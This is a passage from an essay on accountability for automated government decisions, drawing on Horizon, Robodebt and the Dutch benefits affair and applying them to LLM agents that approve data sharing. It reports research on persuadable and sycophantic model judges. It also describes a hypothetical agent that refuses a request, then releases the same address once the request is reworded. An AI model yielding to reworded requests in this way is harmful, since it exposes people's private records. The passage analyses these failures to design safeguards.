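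In Britain, a similar burden fell on people accused of crimes. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran many Post Office branches and kept their accounts on Horizon, a computer system that Fujitsu supplied from 1999. Errors in the software could make Horizon show shortfalls that did not exist. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded that the sub-postmaster repay it, and it prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters for offenses such as theft and false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon data.

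Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, the official law reform body, had recommended dropping the requirement, partly because it thought most computer errors were obvious or due to bad data entry. After Parliament repealed it, the courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. A defendant could rebut the presumption, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of Horizon's faults. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it found that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon.

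The public inquiry into Horizon, led by the retired judge Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its report in July 2025. It found that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the older version of Horizon could make errors, while the Post Office maintained that the system's data was always accurate. It also reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the affair.

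Horizon was accounting software, so applying its lesson to LLM agents is an inference. But an audit log entry recording that a request met every legal condition is also a computer record. If a court presumed the entry correct, the person whose data the agency released would have to prove that the agent had misread the request. The Law Commission's reasoning would be weak here, because an LLM agent's mistake can look like an ordinary, well-written approval.

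### Rulings that changed little

Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal could replace a welfare decision with its own, and its ruling bound the department in that case. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled in March 2017 that debts based on automated averaging were unlawful, and ruled the same way four more times that year, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients could not easily find and use them.

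DHS could have accepted Carney's reasoning or appealed. It did neither, so it could keep raising debts in the same way against everyone else even after losing individual cases. The Federal Court later said that heeding the tribunal, or appealing so that a court could settle the question, would have avoided much of the hardship. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) quotes this passage as a warning to other agencies.

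Ms. Bundy, the manager of the DHS appeals branch, testified that she had not read the key 2017 ruling. She said that even a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year (The New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023). Her objection to reading every decision is fair, but it does not apply to sorting the decisions and sending the important ones to senior officials, as the Royal Commission recommended. The Commission also recommended publishing first-level decisions that raised significant points of law. Language models could help sort the thousands of rulings, and a mistake there would do less harm than one in an access decision, though someone would still have to act on the rulings they found.

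The problem continued after Robodebt. In August 2024 the tribunal cast doubt on how DSS was recalculating debts affected by another method of spreading income over time. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that in October the department announced it would review those debts using its own interpretation of the law rather than the tribunal's. A department may reasonably disagree with a tribunal, and a ruling in one case does not automatically bind it in others. But if the department keeps applying its own view without asking a court to decide, each affected person has to bring the same challenge again.

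Dutch parents had the opposite problem, because the tax administration paid close attention to the courts. In 2009 the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, told the administration that it could reduce an allowance in proportion to an error, and considered the stricter "all or nothing" approach merely arguable. The administration chose the stricter approach and sought court rulings to confirm it. It treated the Council of State's lack of objection as approval, and extended the approach from parents who had not paid their share of the costs to those who had made administrative errors. After another favorable ruling in December 2012, officials told the responsible minister that they had no legal alternative to reclaiming the full amount.

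The Dutch House of Representatives concluded that the administration and the courts had reinforced each other. An appeal could therefore make a harsh rule more secure. The same court condemned how the administration had stopped payments in one group of cases, but the ministry regarded that group as exceptional. The House's second inquiry recommended moving the court's administrative division out of the Council of State and into the judiciary, and making legal aid easier to get.

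### Why access decisions are harder to contest

Each condition is harder to meet when an agency releases or searches someone's records than when it demands money.

| Condition | Demand for money | Release or search of records |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The agency has to contact the person to get paid | The agency can act without contacting the person |
| Reasons | A letter gives at least an amount and a period | The reasons are in a request that the person never sees |
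| Burden of proof | The person may still have payslips or receipts | The person cannot disprove a purpose they do not know |
| Remedy | The agency can cancel the debt or refund the money | The recipient has already seen the data and may have copied it |

The harm may also come from the agency that receives the data. In Romania, the tax authority passed the declared incomes of self-employed people to the health insurance fund, which used them to demand unpaid contributions. The two bodies had arranged the transfer in an unpublished protocol. In 2015 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Bara* that they could not share the data this way without informing the people concerned. Those people had found out about the transfer because the fund billed them. They might never have known if the data had gone to a police force that merely put them on a list.

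Delay also matters more for disclosures than for debts. Appeals against Services Australia, which replaced DHS, took a median of 16 weeks in the 11 months to May 2024, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman. An agency can suspend a debt for that long while a tribunal considers it, but the recipient of a disclosed address could use it many times before the tribunal ruled.

The imbalance could also affect how an LLM agent changes over time. A public body knows when the agent refuses its request and can complain, but a person whose records the agent releases usually does not know and so cannot. Nearly all complaints would therefore favor more disclosure. If the agency adjusted the agent's instructions in response, the agent could become steadily more permissive without anyone having chosen that policy, and the falling number of complaints would look like an improvement.

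### European rights to an explanation

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A law can authorize such decisions if it includes suitable safeguards. The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

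Two rulings by the Court of Justice strengthened these rights. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the lender would owe the customer an explanation that only the agency could give. In February 2025 the court ruled on the case of a woman in Austria who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a formula alone would not be enough. If the company claimed that the details were a trade secret, it had to give them to a court or regulator, which would weigh her right to an explanation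 against the company's interest in secrecy.

If an agency's officials routinely accept an LLM agent's recommendations, the recommendation might count as the decision under the SCHUFA ruling. But Article 22 would still require a significant effect on the person. When an agent approves the release of an address, the obvious effect, such as an arrest or a stopped benefit, comes later and from someone else. A lawyer could argue that disclosure is itself a significant effect because it intrudes on privacy, but neither ruling settled that. Police work falls under a separate directive, and national security is largely outside EU law.

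Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that an organization makes using certain systems that the Act lists as "high-risk". The list includes systems that assess eligibility for public benefits and some used in policing and migration, but it has no entry for systems that approve data sharing between agencies. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for this right. EU legislators have since postponed the main rules on the listed systems to December 2, 2027. The postponement does not name Article 86, but it covers the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the right may have little practical effect before then.

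An internal approval therefore seems to fall largely outside these rights. Even where they apply, a person can ask for an explanation only if they know about the decision.

### What an agent's reasons are worth

An LLM agent can produce an explanation for any decision in seconds, but the explanation is also generated text, and nothing guarantees that it describes how the model reached its answer. A model can also solve some problems without writing out its reasoning, so even the steps it shows may be incomplete. The Austrian ruling requires an account of the principles "actually applied", and an agent's own explanation cannot be relied on to provide one.

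Officials also justify decisions after making them, often with a standard paragraph. A court can at least question an official under oath, and an official who lies risks punishment. But an agency can test an agent in a way it cannot test an official, by running the same request again with one fact changed. If the agent's stated reason for approving a release is a signed agreement, but it also approves the release when the agreement is missing, that reason did not determine the result.

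*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) makes an optimistic case for AI in government decisions. Agencies need expertise to handle complex problems, but that expertise makes their decisions hard for courts and the public to follow. American law has responded by requiring more records and procedure, and overseers often check whether the paperwork exists, not whether the reasoning is right. Caputo's example is a revision of an air pollution standard that took three years to change one number, attracted 700,000 comments and produced a 200-page explanation. AI could translate such material into ordinary language, identify the assumptions behind a conclusion and let outsiders with few resources question a large record.

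Caputo also proposes legal changes. Agencies would keep a dossier on each AI system's purpose, testing and versions. If an update effectively changed the rule a model applied, the agency would have to go through a new legal procedure. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards.

This approach could produce better reasons than many people receive now. An agent could name the missing condition, quote the clause that requires it and specify what evidence would change the result, rather than just state that a request "does not meet the criteria". The requester could check each statement without trusting the agent's account of its own thinking. But Caputo proposes the approach without testing it, and a system that passes an audit can still be wrong about an individual. The reasons also help only if someone reads them, and the person whose data is at stake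 usually has no opportunity to.

### How easily arguments sway a model

A fair decision-maker must be open to argument, but should not simply side with whoever argues best. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested how language models handle this tension. The study used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the judges had disagreed, so that competent lawyers could defend either result. Four models acting as advocates wrote 1,200 arguments of up to 300 words each. Twenty models or settings then acted as judges in about 24,000 trials. In each trial, the judge read the facts and one argument for each side, written by different advocates.

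Suttle and Lillis assigned advocates to sides at random, so if the quality of the argument made no difference, each advocate should have won about half of its trials against any other. They measured how far the results departed from this as |m₁ − m₂| / 2n, where m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins and n is the number of trials between them. A score of 0 means the advocates won equally often, and 0.5 means one always won. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, the score is 0.25.

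Every judge was persuadable, though large commercial models were generally less affected than the others. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won between 58% and about 70% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won from 63% to more than 90% of the time.

The judges' decisions also depended on the order of the parties and their arguments, which has no legal relevance. When the researchers swapped the order, the result changed in 11% of trials for the most stable judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in 58% for the least stable, a small GPT-5 model with minimal reasoning. An explanation that discussed only the law and the facts would have left out part of what determined the outcome. Occasionally, a judge's reasoning seemed to contradict the winner it then named.

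A further test is closer to a data access decision, where usually only the requester argues. The judges first decided each case without arguments. They then received one argument for the opposite result, either in a fresh prompt or as a reply to their earlier answer. The ranges in the table cover two reasoning settings for each model or, for DeepSeek, two versions.

| Judge | Changed its decision, fresh prompt | Changed its decision, reply to its earlier answer |
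|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7–11% | 10–11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11–18% | 55–66% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17–19% | 6–11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29–44% | 75–88% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 74–76% | 46–59% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81–93% | 65–69% |

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, arguing in reply to a refusal was several times more effective than arguing in a new application. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that can result from training a model to be helpful. GPT-5.1, by contrast, was slightly more likely to keep its original answer when it could see that answer. An agency would therefore have to test its own model before deciding how to handle repeated requests.

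These numbers are not error rates, because both sides of each case were defensible and a judge that changed its decision may have been right to do so. The researchers did not give the same task to human judges, and newer models have replaced several of those they tested. Two law graduates who compared the arguments agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs. Still, the model judges consistently ranked GPT-4o as the weakest advocate and neither graduate did, so the models were apparently responding to features that the graduates did not value.

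Human judges can also be swayed by things that should not matter. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The experiment varied whether precedent supported the conviction and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, whereas sympathy had influenced the judges. Law students had behaved more like GPT-4o, so it is debatable whether this made it a better judge. Applying the law this literally would often help with data access decisions that have explicit legal conditions. It would help less when a well-written request stretched a vague purpose, which is closer to the hard cases that Suttle and Lillis used.

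### Who can stand in for the absent person

In some legal systems, people learn about surveillance once secrecy is no longer necessary. US federal wiretap law generally requires notice to the people named in a wiretap order within 90 days after the surveillance ends, although a judge can postpone it. Estonia has a website where residents can see which agencies have looked up their records in several state databases. Delayed notice cannot undo a disclosure, but the person notified may have information that nobody else has. The woman in San Jose whose location a police officer allegedly passed to his cousin could have explained the connection immediately if she had been notified of the search.

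Notifying people can cause problems, particularly in large programs. An agency that wrote to every person whose records it matched would alarm many people about harmless checks, and recipients might soon ignore the letters. In a criminal investigation, even delayed notice can reveal a method or an informant. A website that people can consult avoids some of these problems, but it mainly helps those who already suspect something.

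A special advocate can argue for the absent person before the decision. In British national security cases, this is a lawyer with security clearance who challenges secret evidence on behalf of someone who cannot see it. After reading the evidence, the advocate generally cannot discuss the case with that person without permission, and so may not learn of an innocent explanation. In Queensland, Australia, a public interest monitor can question police applications for surveillance warrants. Lawyers could not do this for hundreds of thousands of routine requests, but they could when an agency decides whether to approve a new sharing program, since that decision affects everyone in the program.

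Another language model could argue against each request at little cost. The results from Suttle and Lillis give this idea some support, because hearing both sides largely removed the pressure to agree with a single user. They also show its weakness, since a requester with a better model than the opponent would tend to win more often. The agency could reduce the effect of argument order by presenting the arguments in both orders and sending the request to an official if the answers differed.

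The UK requires independent approval for many requests for communications data, which shows who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. Since 2019, authorizing officers working under the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, have decided most of these requests from police forces and other public bodies. A specialist at the requesting body first checks the application. The officer can then approve it, refuse it or return it for more information. The requesting body can approve urgent requests itself, and the intelligence agencies can approve many of their own national security requests.

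Unlike notice, this control operates before anyone receives the data. The officers do not answer to the investigators who want it, and they can recognize an unusually broad request because they see requests from many bodies. But they hear only the requester's side and depend largely on the application for the facts. An officer could approve a false but convincing request as easily as an LLM agent could.

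An approver's independence would be hard to preserve if the requesting agency automated the approval. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled in an Estonian case that a public prosecutor could not authorize access to communications data, because the prosecutor directed the investigation and might later bring the charges. The court did not consider AI, but by the same reasoning an AI agent would not be independent if the body that wanted the data wrote the agent's instructions and could change them after a refusal.

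## Accountability: who must answer, to whom and with what consequences

A person who never learns that an agency released her records cannot question the officials behind the release, so someone else must. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organization, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum may be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. It can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

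An agency that publishes its audit logs is transparent, but by this definition it is accountable only if a particular forum can examine the logs and demand an explanation. The consequences need only be possible, and they can be informal, such as a damaged reputation. They can also come from someone other than the forum. For example, many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone, but a parliament can use their findings to pressure a minister.

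Causing harm, being legally liable for it and deserving blame are different matters. The programmers who coded Robodebt's income averaging helped to cause the wrong debts, though they may have had no reason to doubt their instructions. The Australian government paid to settle claims over those debts, but a settlement does not establish which officials were at fault. Anyone can blame someone without hearing their side. Scott Morrison, the minister responsible for Robodebt when Cabinet approved it, had to explain himself to two inquiries. The second cleared him of corruption, but he still had to answer to a body that could have found against him.

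An LLM agent cannot take the actor's place because, although it can generate an explanation on request, it has no job, money or reputation to lose. The FBI gave careless employees a reason to take more care when it suspended their access to surveillance data. Suspending an agent may protect the public, but only the people who run it could have a reason to take more care as a result.

### The problem of many hands

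In a large organization, so many officials can contribute to a decision that it is difficult to hold any of them responsible for the result. Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) finds two common responses inadequate. A leader who "takes responsibility" for everything usually suffers little, and the gesture often ends the search for the people who made the mistakes. Blaming only the organization treats all its members as equally guilty or equally innocent.

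Thompson prefers to ask narrower questions. By the usual criteria, people are responsible for an outcome if they helped cause it, knew what they were doing and were not forced to do it. After an oil spill, perhaps nobody meets that test for the whole disaster, but somebody may meet it for skipping a safety precaution. Executives cannot excuse themselves by saying they did not foresee a particular employee's lapse, because some kinds of lapse are so common that any competent manager should guard against them.

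Even then, the total harm can exceed what individuals can fairly answer for. Thompson therefore proposes responding to a failure by appointing specific people to monitor how the organization is set up and to make or recommend changes. If the organization fails again, everyone will know whom to question. He acknowledges that this involves more people, though with more precise duties. The accountable owner of an LLM agent, the named official who answers for what it does, would be an overseer of this kind.

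### Who answered for Robodebt

The Royal Commission could question people and publish findings, but it could not impose penalties itself. The sealed chapter of its report referred people to the federal police, the National Anti-Corruption Commission, a legal professional body, the public service commissioner and the heads of departments, according to Canberra Daily. The ministers Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek explained in *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report* that the commissioner had recommended keeping the chapter secret to avoid prejudicing later trials or lawsuits. All these investigations had ended by March 2026, and none of the reported outcomes was a criminal charge.

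Disciplinary proceedings produced the most findings. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) reports that independent reviewers examined 16 current and former public servants and found that 12 had breached the service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. Forty-two of the breaches were failures of care and diligence, and only 10 were failures to act honestly and with integrity.

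Two successive heads of DHS, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, accounted for 25 of the breaches. The Australian Public Service Commission reported that in 2017 Campbell failed to ensure the department sought legal advice on the scheme, did not respond adequately to public criticism and whistleblowers, and restarted averaging that August when she knew, or ought to have known, that the debts might be wrong. Leon told the Ombudsman in March 2019 that the department's legal position was "not uncertain". She was then slow to seek the Solicitor-General's advice and, after receiving it, slow to stop averaging.

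Penalties depended on whether the person still worked for the government. Current employees faced reprimands, fines or demotions. Former employees, including Campbell and Leon, faced no formal penalty, but for five years they must disclose the findings if asked when applying for public service work. Some would probably have been dismissed if they had stayed. Parliament had to amend the law in August 2024 because former department heads had argued that the commissioner had no power to investigate them.

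The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate any of the six people referred to it. Its inspector then found that its commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six, and an outside lawyer reconsidered the decision. In March 2026 the commission found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a DHS manager, had told DSS officials that the scheme would not involve averaging, although he intended it to. Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, had misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

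Both had already retired. The anti-corruption commission did not refer them to prosecutors, because their key admissions to its investigators were inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak. In 2017 the government had taken A$11,500 from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse. She told AAP that the lack of consequences was "grossly disappointing but not surprising".

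The forums also disagreed about the same people. The Royal Commission found that Campbell had been knowingly involved in misleading a Cabinet committee. The disciplinary reviewers did not uphold that allegation, and the anti-corruption commission cleared her of corruption.

The central issue in Morrison's case was how far a minister may rely on officials. The Royal Commission had raised the question of whether he knew that the Cabinet proposal was misleading or had dishonestly avoided finding out. The anti-corruption commission concluded that he did not know and had no reason to realize it. The proposal was one of 51 in his portfolio's budget submission, his department had certified it, and ministers worked mainly from short summaries. AAP reported that Morrison welcomed the finding that ministers must be able to rely on their departments' advice.

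Senior officials who pleaded heavy workloads had less success. The disciplinary taskforce said they had to make time to examine legal and ethical risks. It is reasonable to expect more of officials than of a minister here, because checking the proposal was their job. But when a minister relies on a certificate, this protects the public only if the people who sign it have checked the proposal.

The new government said, in a response published by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, that ministers in the previous government bore "ultimate responsibility" for Robodebt. That was a political judgment by their opponents, and it carried no penalty.

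### The Dutch cabinet, parliament and courts

Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned over the childcare benefits affair on January 15, 2021, a month after the first parliamentary inquiry reported. The resignation was more dramatic than any consequence in Australia, but it changed little. The ministers stayed on as caretakers, Rutte's party came first in the election two months later, and he led the next government.

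A few politicians gave up their posts. Menno Snel, the junior finance minister responsible for the allowances, resigned in December 2019. Eric Wiebes, who had held the same post earlier, left the cabinet immediately in January 2021. Lodewijk Asscher, a former social affairs minister, gave up the leadership of the Labour Party. Prosecutors decided that month not to open a criminal investigation. They considered the tax administration immune from prosecution as part of the state, and saw no grounds for pursuing individual officials.

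The second inquiry spread responsibility more widely. In 2024 the Dutch House of Representatives reported that the cabinet and parliament had fallen short, the agencies carrying out the policy had acted unlawfully, and the courts had failed to protect people. It also found that members of parliament had actively contributed to the harsh fraud policy.

Even an accurate finding that every branch of the state failed may leave the problem of many hands unsolved. Thompson makes a similar criticism of the US commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001, which chose not to assign individual blame. For instance, the commission reported that "information was not shared" without identifying who should have shared it, so reformers could not tell which jobs to redesign. The Dutch committee did recommend specific changes, including to the courts and legal aid, but warned that the underlying patterns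 persisted.

### Compensation and its errors

Robodebt's victims received refunds first and compensation later. A class action settled in 2021 and paid out about A$112 million in 2022. The lawyers appealed that settlement in September 2024, after the Royal Commission's report, and the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The Federal Court approved the new settlement on June 23, 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reported that about 125,000 people had registered, an average of about A$3,800 each.

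The law firm managing the settlement expected to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. People who chose an individual assessment would wait until at least mid-2028, almost nine years after the government stopped relying on averaging alone. The settlement is paid with public money, not by the officials who ran the scheme. The New Daily put the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

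The Dutch government may have made the opposite mistake by compensating people it had not wronged. It expected several thousand victims but paid 44,000 people at least €30,000 each. The newspaper NRC, citing seven sources and internal documents, reported that at least 20,000 of them were not victims (NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). If that is right, the government spent at least €600 million in error.

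These parents had qualified because the tax administration had supposedly stopped their allowance without first sending a letter that gave them a chance to respond. Officials warned from the beginning that many had received such letters. Government auditors confirmed in 2026 that records of the letters existed and were accurate, but NRC's sources said that senior officials and politicians had repeatedly blocked use of the records. The ministry did not explicitly deny NRC's findings. It said it could not estimate the number of wrong payments without reassessing every file, and that it had chosen to believe parents because of a "widely shared assumption" that the records were incomplete.

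That choice is understandable, since the original injustice was partly a refusal to believe parents. But believing them as a rule, without checking the records, was also a systematic error, and leaders again ignored their staff's warnings. An agency that wrongly released data and did not trust its logs would face the same problem. It would have to either compensate everyone who said they were affected or demand proof from people who had never seen the request.

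### Could an AI agent leave nobody responsible?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" for machines that learn. Applied to an LLM agent that decides access to data, the argument runs as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they could control and foresee it.
2. No official controls or foresees a model's individual decisions.
3. So no official is responsible for those decisions.
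4. The agent cannot be responsible either, because it cannot answer for its conduct or face consequences.
5. So nobody is responsible.

The second premise is largely true. In the study by Suttle and Lillis, reversing the order of the parties changed many of the models' legal decisions, and an official could hardly have predicted which ones. But nobody at DHS considered Robodebt's debts individually either, and the inquiries could still find people at fault because they examined decisions about the scheme as a whole.

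Some of the fault lay in the choice to deploy the scheme. The anti-corruption commission blamed the compliance branch's "profound ignorance" of social security law, its failure to involve the department's lawyers properly, and a rushed timetable. It thought competent independent legal advice would very likely have stopped Cabinet from approving the scheme without a change in the law. Other findings, such as those against Campbell, concerned warnings that officials ignored.

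The failure to stop the scheme did the most damage. The Royal Commission found that its unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent by early 2017. According to figures in the government's response, DHS carried out about 220,000 reviews before then and about 929,000 afterwards, so roughly four-fifths took place after the people in charge should have stopped.

It also matters whether officials could foresee the general kind of error, even if they did not know which people it would affect. Justice Murphy of the Federal Court wrote in 2021 that it should have been obvious to ministers and senior officials that averaging would misjudge people with irregular pay.

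Defenders of the argument can reply that averaging was an easy case, because anyone could have found its flaw with a calculator. A general-purpose model fails in less obvious ways. In Shapira and colleagues' experiment, one agent refused to reveal a Social Security number but then sent the whole email that contained it. Even a careful official might not have thought to test for that. An LLM agent also involves more companies, each of which sees only part of the system, and a developer may change the model after the agency has tested it.

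This reply is strongest for the first failure of a new kind. Once researchers have published an example, agencies have less excuse for overlooking it. Officials also still decide what an agent is allowed to do, and if they cannot foresee how it will fail, they have a good reason not to let it release records that nobody can take back.

Imposing consequences may be the harder problem. Murphy saw little evidence that ministers and officials knew Robodebt was unlawful, as opposed to being in a position where they should have known it was unreliable. The anti-corruption commission's two adverse findings both involved deliberate deception. An official who carelessly deploys an LLM agent will seldom know that a particular release is unlawful, so a test that requires knowledge or intent will rarely apply. A duty of care fits better, but in Australia people who had left the public service escaped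 penalties for breaching it.

### One wrongful release and five parties

Suppose a tax office uses an LLM agent to handle requests from a benefits agency. Their agreement allows the agent to release a person's address only for an open fraud case with a case number. An investigator asks for a woman's address without giving a case number, and the agent refuses. He then asks for her full tax record "to confirm her identity", and the agent sends the record, which includes her address.

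An integrator, a company that connects AI models to a customer's systems, had used another company's model to build the agent for the tax office. The table is based on the assumption that the tax office had tested the agent with ordinary requests but not with reworded ones.

| Party | What it knew | What it could have done | Who could question it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | He had no case number | Opened a case or dropped the request | His superiors, a disciplinary body or, for deliberate misuse, a court |
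| Accountable owner at the tax office | The agent's limits and the gaps in its tests | Tested reworded requests; suspended the agent after earlier mistakes | The agency head, auditors, an ombudsman |
| Head of the tax office | The agent could release records without a person's approval | Required an independent test before launch; withheld permission | The minister, parliament, the audit office |
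| Integrator | The case-number rule was only an instruction to the model, and the agent could open full records | Made the software block requests without a number; limited the agent to addresses | The tax office under its contract, a court, in some countries a privacy regulator |
| Model developer | Its models sometimes give way to reworded requests, but nothing about this agreement | Trained the model to resist them; warned customers | Its customers, a court, an AI regulator where one has the power |

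Only the investigator knew that this request failed the condition. He may say he assumed the agent would refuse anything improper, but that is a weak excuse because it had just refused him. But the owner and the integrator could have prevented the release more reliably, since a required field would have stopped every such request, whatever the investigator's motives.

Small changes in the facts would shift responsibility. If a colleague had reported a similar release a month earlier and the owner had done nothing, the owner would be in much the same position as Campbell in 2017. If the developer had replaced the model the week before without telling anyone, the owner's tests would not have covered the agent in use, and the developer would have more to explain. If the owner had asked to suspend the agent and the agency head had refused, most of the owner's responsibility would pass to the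 head. An owner without the power to stop the agent would mainly be someone for others to blame. The Robodebt taskforce repeatedly saw very senior leaders point to their peers, superiors and junior staff to explain their own inaction.

The agency head cannot read every decision, and the public service commissioner said department heads need not "know and micro-manage everything". Under the reasoning that cleared Morrison, she could rely on a certificate that the agent was safe to use, unless she had reason to think nobody had tested the agent properly.

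None of the forums in the table can readily question all five parties. An ombudsman's powers typically cover public bodies. A court can act only if someone brings a case, and the woman cannot bring one if she does not know about the release. A public inquiry with legal powers could summon everyone, but governments seldom hold one until thousands of people have suffered harm.

### What an agency cannot pass to its supplier

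The tax office's contract could require the integrator to pay for the harm its mistakes cause, but the office would still have to answer to the public for releasing the record. The Australian taskforce said that delegating functions "is not the same as delegating accountability". It was referring to managers and their staff, but the principle applies at least as well to contractors, whom a parliament or an ombudsman may find harder to question.

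EU privacy law makes a similar division. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. Normally the tax office would be the controller, and the integrator would be a processor if it ran the agent. Someone harmed by unlawful processing can generally claim full compensation from the controller. They can also claim full compensation from the processor if the processor broke its own duties under the law or acted against the controller's lawful instructions. Whichever pays can recover a share from the other. The developer's position depends on the arrangement. If the tax office ran the model on its own computers, the developer might never handle the woman's data.

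The objection to placing most of the burden on the agency is that the suppliers know more. The developer has seen how its model behaves for many customers, and a small agency may have little power to negotiate. But the developer cannot check its model against every government's sharing agreements. A reasonable division of responsibility would have the developer disclose known weaknesses and announce model changes, the integrator build fixed legal conditions into the software, and the agency decide whether the result is good enough for the records at stake.

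The contract should also require both sides to record the instructions they give each other. DHS hired the consulting firm PwC in 2017 to help fix Robodebt's operational problems, and paid in full but never received the final report. The Royal Commission found that Campbell had told a PwC employee not to provide it, so that the Ombudsman would not discover that the scheme was unlawful. In 2025 the anti-corruption commission ordered PwC to produce any record of an instruction or decision not to complete the report. PwC produced eight documents, but none recorded such a communication or decision from DHS.

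## Human review: when a person in the process makes a difference

An agency that must answer for an automated decision usually uses human review, in which a person examines the automated output and can change or refuse it. Spatola observed in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026) that keeping "a human in the loop" is fast becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI.

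The argument for human review is that an official who approves an agent's proposal has made the decision, and so either catches a mistake or is answerable for it. This holds only if the official sees enough to notice an error, has time to look, has the power and an incentive to refuse, and leaves a record of refusals. Otherwise, the agent has in effect made the decision alone, under the official's name.

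### What Robodebt's staff had done

IDM reported that the Royal Commission found Robodebt's automation had been a key factor in the harm by "removing the human element". Raymond Sun, a lawyer at Herbert Smith Freehills, understood the commission's basic message to be that a human should have been in the loop.

Before the scheme, DHS staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read the file, asked the recipient whether there was a simple explanation, and if necessary required the employer to supply detailed pay information. According to the commission's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the new scheme's savings depended on reducing, and preferably eliminating, human involvement at DHS. DHS deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off the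 letters and told compliance officers to direct people to the website. By January 27, 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

Putting staff back would not have been enough, however. In 2015, before the online system existed, DHS ran a manual version of the program, which the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A* counts as part of Robodebt. Staff handled those cases, but if a recipient did not respond, DHS still relied on the tax data to raise a debt. In earlier years, the officer's inquiry to the employer had protected people, but the manual program did not require that inquiry. An official who approves an LLM agent's proposals without consulting any other source is in much the same position as the staff of 2015.

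### Seeing enough to notice an error

The Dutch officials who checked the risk model's highest-scoring applications received no information about why a score was high, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). EDRi's *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines* says that parents who asked what they had done wrong got no answer, partly because the officials did not know either. This finding comes from Amnesty rather than the first parliamentary inquiry.

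The officials could still judge the application, but they could not judge the score. Someone who knows only that a case is "high risk" may keep looking until they find a small fault, which was especially dangerous under the "all or nothing" approach.

An LLM agent can explain its decision on every request, but its explanations can make human review worse. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that fluent explanations make a model's advice seem more credible. Earlier research summarized in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone. An official has to redo the whole task if the agent says only that a request "complies with the agreement", but can check the explanation in seconds if it quotes the clause that requires a case number and shows where the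 number appears in the request.

### Experiments with caseworkers and other reviewers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when other evidence should raise doubts. It leads people to follow wrong advice and to overlook problems the machine did not flag. Researchers had studied it in aviation, medicine and the military long before language models. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey found that people were especially likely to skip their own checks when they had a lot to attend to.

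In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers on a task close to an official's work. The caseworkers came from nonprofit organizations in Los Angeles and help people apply for food assistance, but do not decide the applications. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers prepared the suggestions in advance, which let them set the chatbot's accuracy at ten levels between 53% and 100%.

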